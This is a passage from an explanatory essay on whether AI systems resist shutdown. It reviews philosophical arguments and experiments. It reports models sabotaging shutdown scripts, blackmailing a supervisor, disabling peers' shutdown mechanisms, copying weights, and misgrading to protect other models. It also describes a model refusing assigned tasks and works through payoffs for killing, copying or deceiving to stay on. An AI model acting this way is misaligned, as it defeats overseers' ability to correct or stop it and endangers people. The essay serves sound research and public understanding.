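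Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* summarises an objection he developed with the philosopher Simon Friederich. People and animals cling to life because natural selection weeded out the ones that didn't. AI systems don't evolve like that, because their designers decide which ones get to "reproduce" and choose them for being friendly, cooperative and obedient, much as farmers did with domestic animals. Boudry and Friederich were replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to natural selection.

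The objection is good against people who argue from evolution, as the historian Yuval Noah Harari did at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), he said that four billion years of evolution have shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. The article suggests that this view of evolution may be skewed.

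But it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, which is about a chess robot that didn't evolve and feels no fear. Natural selection explains why survival is a final goal for animals. The robot values survival only as an instrumental goal, and any goal that shutdown would block can lead a system to value survival this way. Omohundro says people have often told him that his argument "only applies to evolved systems". He replies that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. For example, a company's board may fight a hostile takeover without believing that the company is alive.

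The comparison with domestic animals is more useful, because it is about what goals AI systems will have. If developers reliably breed systems that want to obey, those systems will let people switch them off. But a breeder can select only for behavior he can observe. A developer who keeps the systems that cooperate in tests will keep both those that want to cooperate and any that cooperate to avoid being scrapped. The chess robot that behaves well when its chance of getting caught is above 8% presents the same problem.

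Boudry accepts that AI systems might go feral, as domestic animals sometimes do, by escaping their developers and copying themselves. He thinks self-replicating AI should probably be illegal, because anything that survived millions of rounds of selection would resist being switched off. So he and Omohundro agree that a machine could try to preserve itself, but disagree about whether self-preservation requires a long history of selection or only a goal.

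### "Only if someone builds it in"

A simpler objection is that an AI system has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this view to a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research at the time. Boudry similarly says that designers should reject Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires robots to protect their own existence.

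The chess robot is a counterexample. It is programmed only to win games, but it still does better by resisting shutdown, with 98 wins instead of the 90 it gets by doing nothing. Leaving out an instruction to survive therefore isn't enough to prevent resistance. LeCun's view is easier to defend if "building it in" includes choosing a goal that shutdown would interfere with. Designers choose what they train a system to do, and they could choose a short, limited task.

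*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search through positions on a board, so more computing power will never lead it to think of robbing a bank or guarding its plug. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro defines his robot as a system that chooses actions in the world. The article concedes that a system able to plan in the world could find the tactics he describes, and compares it to an armed military drone that someone has taught to play chess. The argument therefore depends on whether people build systems with goals in the wider world. The developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using files, email and the internet, are trying to do so.

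### From a useful goal to a pursued one

Several philosophers have recently questioned how much instrumental convergence can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with many final goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

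Money would help David Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, staying on may be useful to a system that still doesn't resist shutdown, because resisting would interfere with its other goals. The chess robot resists because it has only one goal, and it might not if it also gave some weight to its owner's wishes.

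Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which supporters often cite as a mathematical proof of instrumental convergence. Roughly, the theorem says that for most possible goals, it is better to move to a state that keeps more options open. Being off is a state with no way out, so avoiding it is better for most goals. As a simplified example, suppose that a system can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being off. If we know nothing about its goals, we have to treat each state as equally likely to be its favorite, so the chance that it most wants to be off is 1%, and the chance that it prefers some other state is 99%.

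In his reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with what he calls Dreamland, 300 states in which the system harmlessly counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same counting, the chance that the system's favorite state is one of these is 300/399, or about 75%. Most systems would then choose to go to Dreamland, and designers could make AI safe by telling it that Dreamland exists. If this is absurd because any sensible system would regard all 300 states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide in the original argument too.

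He adds that the number of bad things an agent could do is weak evidence of what it will do. He could rob, blackmail or murder an old lady instead of helping her across the road. A longer list of crimes wouldn't make any of them more likely, because his upbringing gave him values that rule them out.

A supporter of the theorem can answer that the counting was meant only for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. Anyone who knows how Thorstad was brought up knows a lot about his. The question is whether training tells people as much about an AI system's goals. In some cases it clearly failed to produce the intended goal. Thorstad himself describes a simple agent that learned to collect keys when its designers were training it to open chests. But he doubts that modern language models would make such large mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer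 with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that the model can identify the right answer. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about whether a system that can identify the right answer will therefore act on it, and a conversation can't settle that. Experiments that give models a task and the means to interfere with their own shutdown are a better test.

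In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument. He considers what an agent that maximises expected utility would probably do if its final goals were chosen at random. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the idea may predict little, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a job in Paris and a job in Tokyo each create some opportunities and rule out others, so someone who doesn't know a woman's plans can't predict which she will take, but could much more easily predict that she will prefer either job to prison.

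Shutdown is more like prison because it leaves a system with almost no options. The argument therefore better supports the prediction that a system would rather stay on than any prediction about what it would do next. Tarsney also finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which makes it more relevant to a superintelligence than to weaker systems.

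The philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes a position between these two. According to Tarsney, he accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. According to Thorstad, he finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. If he is right, a system that avoids shutdown to keep its options open could have the same reason to keep people around.

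### Designs that make a system indifferent

If a system would resist shutdown because being off means achieving less of its goal, designers could try to make up for that loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a general way to do this, which Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. It adds a reward to the system's goal so that being shut down counts for as much as continuing to run, and otherwise leaves the system's behavior unchanged. For example, designers could credit the chess robot with 100 wins when someone shuts it down, the same as its expected total if it kept running. Resisting would then leave it 2 games worse off.

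The credit has to be exactly right. If it is 105, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving. If it is 90, a 10% risk of shutdown still means losing one game on average, so the robot would resist if resisting lost it less than that. Even a perfect credit gives it no reason to keep the switch working. If disabling the switch freed up a little time for chess, the robot would disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this approach can at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

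Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in 2016. A robot that people keep interrupting might learn to avoid the interruptions. They showed that some learning methods still arrive at the behavior they would have learned without interruptions, as long as there are limits on how often the interruptions happen. This keeps the interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but it doesn't address Omohundro's argument, which is about a system that already understands what the switch does.

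Boudry suggests building the limits into the goal. A system would pursue its task only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and any resistance to shutdown would reduce its reward to zero. This works well for the chess robot in the original example, because resisting would reduce its expected wins from 90 to 0. But if the robot knows that shutdown is certain, its expected wins are 0 whether or not it resists, so the penalty no longer deters it. If it then has a 5% chance of resisting without triggering the penalty, resisting raises its expected wins from 0 to 5.

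Limited goals can also have odd effects. A designer might tell the robot to win the highest possible share of the games it plays, so that being switched off would not lower its score. But after winning its first game, the robot would have a perfect record, and the safest way to keep that record would be to never play again.

Another difficulty is that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, so the resulting goal may not be the one they intended. This applies to a clause about shutdown as much as to the rest of the goal. Indifference to shutdown may still be possible, and even an imperfect design could make resistance rarer, but no design has yet been shown to remove the problem.

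### From resisting to killing

Omohundro argues further that if the chess robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. He concludes that the drive for self-protection would turn the robot into a killer.

This is too quick. That the goal doesn't forbid murder means only that the robot will judge murder by its effect on chess, and it may have cheaper ways to stay in operation. Go back to the robot that can expect 90 wins if it does nothing. Suppose that it can kill the roboticist, which removes the threat from him and costs 2 games, but brings a 5% chance that other people will destroy it. It can then expect 95 − 2 = 93 wins. It could instead make itself useful and persuade him to keep it running, which costs half a game and lowers the risk of shutdown from 10% to 2%. That gives it 98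 − 0.5 = 97.5 wins. Or it could spend one game's worth of time making a copy that would win 95 games if it were off, and expect

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 − 1 = 98.5 wins.

Killing would protect the system better than doing nothing, but persuading people or copying itself would work better than killing. A system facing destruction might also bargain. Omohundro suggests it could agree to adopt law-abiding goals, as a criminal might agree to rehabilitation, if it could keep some of its original goals.

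These figures are invented, and with different ones murder would be the robot's best option. If killing the roboticist meant giving up only one game and carried no risk, the robot could expect 99 wins, slightly more than from copying itself. A more powerful system might well have less to fear from retaliation, so it is little reassurance that a weaker one spares people. Bostrom similarly warns that a system that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal would stop as soon as it expected to do better by destroying humanity. Methods that don't involve killing aren't harmless either, since a system with copies on a thousand computers may be impossible to switch off.

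Even so, a system that aims to stay on has a reason to deal with threats to its operation, but it needs a further reason to choose killing over other responses. To target all of humanity rather than one roboticist, it would have to treat nearly everyone as a threat or have some other goal that a world without people would serve.

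## What the shutdown experiments show

Since 2025, researchers have tested the argument about the chess robot on real AI systems by giving language models a task and the means to interfere with their own shutdown. Some models interfere, and in a few experiments they do so nearly every time. Researchers disagree about why. A model may ignore a shutdown only to finish its sums, in which case clearer instructions may be enough to stop it. If it values staying switched on, it would be much closer to HAL.

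### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published their first results in 2025 and a later paper this year. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive study of its kind. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

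Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had orders to complete a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. It is more surprising that some of them kept resisting after the researchers told them not to. When the researchers put an instruction to allow the shutdown in the user's message, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when they added that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

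Palisade also found more resistance when it put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing orders a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, than when it put it in the user's message. This is odd because developers generally use the system prompt for rules that users shouldn't be able to override. With the instruction there, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated this part of the experiment and found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 8% to 22%, so the two results roughly agree.

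Thorstad argues that Palisade's results are weak evidence about catastrophe, because the researchers tried only one kind of task and nobody would have come to harm if the models had kept going. He also thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This understates the resistance among those twelve. GPT-5 and o3 behaved well once the user's message told them to allow shutdown, but o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of runs despite an explicit instruction in the system prompt.

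### What clear instructions change

If a user tells a model to finish some problems but also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them, the two instructions conflict. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether this conflict explained the resistance. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

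| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning came | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That complying took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after the team wiped it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

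The team counted a run as a success only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, which it did 7% of the time. Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. It often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, as an office worker might on hearing that the power was about to go off.

Gemini complied every time after being told it would be replaced, which suggests it had no strong preference for staying in operation. The team also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each, and both always complied when the instructions were clear or the task was already complete.

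It isn't clear why DeepMind's instruction eliminated resistance when Palisade's clearest instruction didn't. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than DeepMind's. One difference is that DeepMind's instruction also told the models how to comply, because Gemini sometimes mistook doing nothing for accepting a shutdown. The BlueDot participant then tried DeepMind's wording in Palisade's environment, and o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs. None of these follow-ups tested Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

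A result of zero also doesn't prove that a model never resists. If a model resisted in 1% of runs on average, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so DeepMind's result all but rules out a rate that high in its environment. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At that rate, a system that people shut down a million times a day would resist about 100 times daily. The BlueDot result is weaker evidence, because a model that resisted in 1% of runs would have a 37% chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs.

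The DeepMind team concluded that its results pointed to accidents caused by unclear orders rather than models with aims of their own, though it didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. A critic replied in the comments that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, clear instructions worked only because today's models prioritize following instructions over finishing the task, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a smarter system might find. One of the researchers answered that the model had a reason to stay on for one particular task, which is different from a general tendency to preserve itself.

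They mostly disagree about what counts as self-preservation. In the terms used for the chess robot, the experiment is decent evidence against self-preservation as a final goal and consistent with self-preservation as an instrumental one. A system that obeys clear orders may still have a preference against doing what they require. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which dropped something it had picked up on a walk when he asked, even though it would rather have eaten it.

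### Threats of replacement

In Anthropic's best-known experiment, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic described the experiment in the Claude 4 system card, the safety document it published with the model in 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic then tested models from several developers in similar scenarios and found blackmail and leaks of confidential information, which they called agentic misalignment.

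The study also included a highly contrived scenario in which an executive was in mortal danger and the model could let him die. Most of the models let him die in at least some runs. This is the closest the experiments come to HAL's story, and it is a reason to take the question seriously. Like that story, though, it doesn't show that an AI with a reason to kill one man would also have a reason to kill everyone.

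The scenarios may also have encouraged the behavior. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research that Google DeepMind published in March. The researchers found that blackmail and similar behavior in earlier tests came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without that emphasis, the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. They said businesses hardly ever write such prompts.

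This makes the blackmail results a poor guide to how often deployed models would do such things. But they still show what some models can do under pressure, and a user who badly wants a job done may unintentionally create that pressure.

### Protecting other models

When a model sabotages its own task, the goal of finishing that task can't explain the sabotage. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two Californian universities tested for this kind of sabotage in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave a model work at a fictional company called OpenBrain, such as grading another AI model or managing the server that held the other model's files. The model could learn from documents that doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, but nobody asked it to prevent this.

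All eight models tested protected the other model to some extent. Some gave it higher marks than it deserved, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97%. The models also protected those they had worked badly with, though less often. Some broke the rules only when it seemed that nobody was watching.

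Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut the other model down. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Claude seems to have learned not to harm people and applied that lesson too widely. Potter and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text and a genuine motive to preserve the other model. Song told Kahn that they don't know which explanation is right.

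They also found that models protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model present and in 1% without one. The 1% fits DeepMind's finding that self-preservation is rare when prompts don't stress the goal. A simple preference for staying on doesn't easily explain the jump to 31%, since the model had as much to lose when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, the other model would "lose its partner", which sounds more like something a character in a story about friendship would say than a calculation about survival.

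High rates in an invented company don't show how often this would happen in a real one. But Potter and colleagues repeated the weight-copying test with two software tools that companies use to run AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. If this happens in practice, having AI systems supervise each other could fail as a safeguard even when no system is trying to protect itself.

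### Asking models whether to replace themselves

Another way to look for self-preservation is to ask a model the same question in two opposing roles. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 made-up scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on average. Each model answered once as the current system and once as its possible replacement, with the same scores both times. A model that recommends against replacement because the improvement is too small to justify the trouble should do so in both roles. The researchers counted a scenario as showing self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system, but recommended the replacement when playing the replacement.

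Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The highest rate was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models often invented drawbacks of switching when they were the system in use and dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement. General ability didn't predict the rates. GPT-5.1's rate was 20.3%, and the rate for its more capable successor, GPT-5.2, was 61.3%.

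Some of this could be chance. A model that chose by coin toss in each role would favor itself both times in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scenarios, so a rate near 25% would mean little on its own. But such a model would vote against itself in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this was extremely rare.

The models also judged the scenarios as outsiders. A model's recommendations when it played the replacement usually matched its outside judgment, but those it made as the system in use often didn't, at least in the most biased models. So most of the inconsistency came from arguing against being replaced, not from overselling the replacement. But when the new system was only very slightly better, the models often chose to keep the old one even as outsiders, so some of the reluctance is probably ordinary caution.

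The results still have a more natural explanation than a preference for survival. The models were speaking for a role the researchers had just given them, much as a sales representative who changes employers praises the new employer's product. When the researchers used real products and real scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Either replacement would have put it out of service, so the difference looks more like a preference for its own developer's models than for survival. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with worse scores, which suggests that its low rate of bias may partly be excessive deference.

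The models in this experiment only gave advice and could not act on it, so a rate of 77.7% here isn't comparable to a similar rate in Palisade's experiment, which measured whether models interfered with a shutdown.

### Telling the explanations apart

The same act can have several causes, and an experiment can separate them only by changing one condition at a time. The table pairs each of the four main explanations with a condition that bears directly on it.

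| Explanation | Condition that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is trying to finish its task | Google DeepMind asks for shutdown after the task is complete | All three models always comply |
| The instructions are ambiguous | Google DeepMind says that shutdown has priority | Gemini's compliance rises from 84% to 100% |
| The model is playing a role or suspects a test | Migliarini and colleagues tell two Qwen models that the scenario is an evaluation | No real change in one; an apparent fall from 33% to 20% in the other |
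| The model has learned to prefer continuing | Google DeepMind says that it will wipe and replace the model | All three models always comply |

The first explanation has the best support. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, such as submitting an analysis before a machine shuts down or keeping a computing project within its budget. Each task had an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as tampering with shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

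Models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved method worked. When the researchers blocked the approved method, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the number rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two other conditions, the rules permitted the shortcut, and models used it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in less than 1% when it didn't. So the shortcut's usefulness for the task matters, as Omohundro would predict, but the models showed little sign of planning against anyone. In most of the cases, they tried the approved method first.

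Vague rules also raised the number of shortcuts, from 4 to 14 in 210 runs. Blocking the approved method had a larger effect, which suggests that ambiguity mostly lets a model do what its task already gives it a reason to do.

Suspicion of a test is much harder to assess, because it could push a model either way. The model may try to get round the shutdown if it thinks this is part of a puzzle, or behave better than usual if it thinks somebody is checking its safety. DeepMind found signs of the first effect in Gemini. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning included the idea that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. After the team told it to comply, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included this idea.

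Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found signs of the second. One Gemini model wrote that breaking the rules would make it fail an alignment test. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly mentioned a test, and the model behaved well in 10 of those, but a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. The fall from 33% to 20% in the table could be another sign, since it occurred in the Qwen model that reasons at length before answering. But that model's rate varied so much between repeated runs that the fall may be due to chance.

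The results so far can be explained without a learned preference for continuing to run, but a few are also consistent with one. When Migliarini and colleagues told the Qwen model that lacked extended reasoning to accept replacement, its rate of self-preservation was still 32%, down from 77%. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites an older study by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback, the method developers use to make them helpful. Those were answers to a questionnaire, and a model can learn to talk about shutdown in a certain way without acquiring any tendency to resist it.

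An unfinished task and unclear priorities explain nearly all of the results in Palisade's experiment. They can't explain why models protect each other, which seems more likely to come from role-play or from applying a rule against harm too broadly. No experiment has yet tested which of these two explanations is right.

### Whether stories teach the behavior

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including novels, film scripts and decades of argument about HAL. A model given a story about a computer facing disconnection might continue it in the usual way, by having the computer resist. If so, Kubrick and Clarke helped to cause this behavior rather than predicting it.

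Training text can have effects like this. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which training on outdated names for birds led a model to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues built a system to search for ordinary-looking training data with unexpected effects, and found 6,575 small datasets that each brought out one of eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data could identify a resulting behavior 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

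This supports the idea that training text can teach resistance, but it also weakens the claim that HAL in particular is to blame. If dull material with no obvious connection to shutdown can have the same effect, removing every rebellious computer from the training text might not prevent it. Ye and colleagues further trained existing models on small datasets, and they were searching for material that would produce this effect. Their results don't show how much the stories in a model's original training contribute.

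Other evidence suggests that the effect of such stories is limited. If models were mainly acting out a familiar plot, more dramatic scenarios should produce more resistance. In DeepMind's experiment, a threat to wipe the model and replace it with a newer one produced no resistance once the instructions were clear, even though that threat is much closer to HAL's situation than a routine shutdown is. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added what they call existential framing to their tasks, the number of shortcuts hardly changed, from 4 to 3 in 210 runs.

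HAL is a particularly poor model for how AI systems protect each other. In Clarke's novel, HAL's two sister computers on Earth report its mistake, whereas the Gemini models in Potter's experiments would probably have concealed it. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), an article about those experiments, still links them to HAL in its title.

Texts other than fiction might also teach a model to value survival. Kahn points to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. It says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of models it has withdrawn. Kahn suggests that Claude might infer from this that preventing deletion is important, although the constitution never tells it to protect itself or other AI systems.

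A proper test would train two models from scratch on the same text, except that one would see no stories or discussions about AI systems resisting shutdown. If both models resisted equally often, that material could be ruled out as a major cause. If only the model that had seen it resisted, developers could reduce the behavior fairly easily by leaving such material out of training. Resistance copied from a novel could still do as much damage as resistance a model worked out for itself.

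### A real attack with another motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

This was a real break-in at a company, and it shows that AI agents can do serious harm without anyone threatening to switch them off. It is better evidence that AI systems can be dangerous when they pursue a task too hard than that they fear death, so looking only for self-preservation would have missed this danger.

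### How to read the next experiment

New results of this kind appear every few months, usually under an alarming headline. These checks help to show how much a result means.

1. Find the exact instructions. If nobody told the model that shutdown came before its task, it may simply have chosen between two orders. See whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.
2. Look for a version in which the task is already complete. A model that resists then has some other reason to stay on.
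3. Check what counts as resistance. Saving work before a shutdown, advising against a replacement and disabling a switch are very different acts, but each can become a percentage in a headline.
4. See whether the model had an honest way out. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, two Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved method was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they could formally report the problem instead.
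5. Ask whether the model suspected a test, and whether suspicion would have made it behave better or worse.
6. Look at the results for each model. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.
7. Count the runs, especially behind a zero. No resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of 1% or even 2%.
8. Ask who would have been hurt. A model that goes on doing sums after a shutdown warning has harmed nobody, and an experiment bears on extinction only if staying on requires the model to harm people when it has other ways to protect itself.

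## Whether people would be in its way

To threaten all of humanity, and not only the people near its off switch, a system would need goals that conflict more broadly with human survival. A system indifferent to whether people live or die might take the matter and energy they need, or treat them as a threat. Its industry might ruin the places where they live. People might also lose out in an economy that machines run, or be harmed in a war between machines.

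### Matter and energy

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* starts with the energy in the biosphere, meaning everything that lives on Earth. Animals already survive by eating plants and one another, and a machine could burn them all as fuel to do whatever it was going to do slightly sooner. The Sun has far more energy, but Soares argues that the system could take both. The biosphere would be worth burning if it held more energy than it would take to collect, just as a man with a good salary may still pick up a £20 note in the street.

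However, an AI would gain little energy from burning living things. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in its plants and animals. Burning everything that lives on a field would therefore yield as much energy as ten days of sunlight. If each human body holds about 5 × 10⁸ joules, eight billion of them would power today's world economy for little more than two days. The land people live on would be worth much more to an AI than their bodies, so the popular image of an AI that kills people for their atoms is misleading.

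A system might also find people useful alive, as workers or trading partners. Soares replies that this would protect them only until it could build something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of those left are alive because some people like horses. The comparison supports the idea that being useful is poor protection, but it is weaker evidence that a system would kill people, since horse numbers fell partly because owners bred fewer of them.

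### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions, one of which contains people. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region. It has a stock of resources, such as energy, matter or technology. Some actions need resources and some produce them. When everything is over, the agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds the scores up:

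*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.

The agent follows whichever plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

The model's main idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may tie up some resources for a while but permanently costs nothing and produces new resources. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make and later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about cheap lunches:

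1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can get a cheap lunch there using only spare resources, at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. Doing so can't lower its score.
2. If those resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

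Suppose a system can make 1,000 paperclips without touching the region where people live, or 1,005 if it uses that region's resources. An indifferent system will use them. So will a system whose objective counts the worst possible outcome for the region as a loss of 3 paperclips, because its score would still be at least 1,005 − 3 = 1,002. If the objective counts that outcome as a loss of 7, using the resources could reduce the score to 998, and the third result no longer applies.

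In an example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. An agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose that people live in a region that reads 1011, and the agent's only goal is to get as many 1s as possible in its own region, which reads 0000. If it leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of its own digits to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of the people's digits, it can change all four of its own and end up with twice as many 1s.

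The people's region might not be safe even if the agent cared about it. An agent that wanted 1s there too would change or burn nearly every 0, whatever pattern the people preferred. So being important to a powerful system is safe only if the system wants roughly what people want for themselves.

The model is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an indifferent system would ignore people, but its three results show only that the agent will take something from the region. A few solar panels in an empty desert would count. The agent strips the region almost bare only in the Bit Universe, where every digit yields energy and the agent can use nearly all of it. The people there also can't fight back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trading with people might be the easiest way to get resources from them if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity. They also assume an agent that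 always finds the best plan, which no real system could do.

### People as a threat

Soares argues that even if people themselves were no danger to a superintelligence, another one that they built might be. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them all while they try to evade it, or than making everything the system owns strong enough to withstand a rival. This argument doesn't depend on how much energy people's land would yield.

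*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes what an AI that wanted to preserve itself might do once it was strong enough to stop hiding its goals. It would try to stop depending on people, then make sure they could never disable it. It could do that by killing everyone, but it could also take away the means to build another AI, such as the factories that make advanced computer chips.

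In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a powerful system could make people harmless for a tiny share of its resources. Another commenter suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. A rough calculation shows that the share depends on when the system does this. If one guard per person used 1,000 watts, guarding eight billion people would take 8 × 10¹² watts, or about 40% of the energy humanity uses today. Once energy use had grown 600-fold, guarding them would take less than 0.1%. Guarding everyone would therefore be much harder for a system that had only just taken power than for one that had held it for decades. Christiano likewise thinks that killing most people to win a conflict is more plausible for weak AI than for very powerful AI.

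The most dangerous time may be before either side is secure. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which the AI system can stay peaceful or seize control, and the human authorities can trust it or try to shut it down first. The game can end peacefully or violently, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

For example, suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to the system, seizing control from people who trust it is worth 8, and a fight in which both sides attack is worth 4. If it stays peaceful and people shut it down, it gets 0. If it thinks that people will strike with probability *p*, staying peaceful is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), while attacking is worth

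8 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* = 8 − 4*p*.

Attacking is better if *p* is above one third, so a system that prefers peace may still attack because it expects people to strike first. People can reason the same way about the system, and any preparation by one side gives the other more reason to attack.

### Heat and darkness

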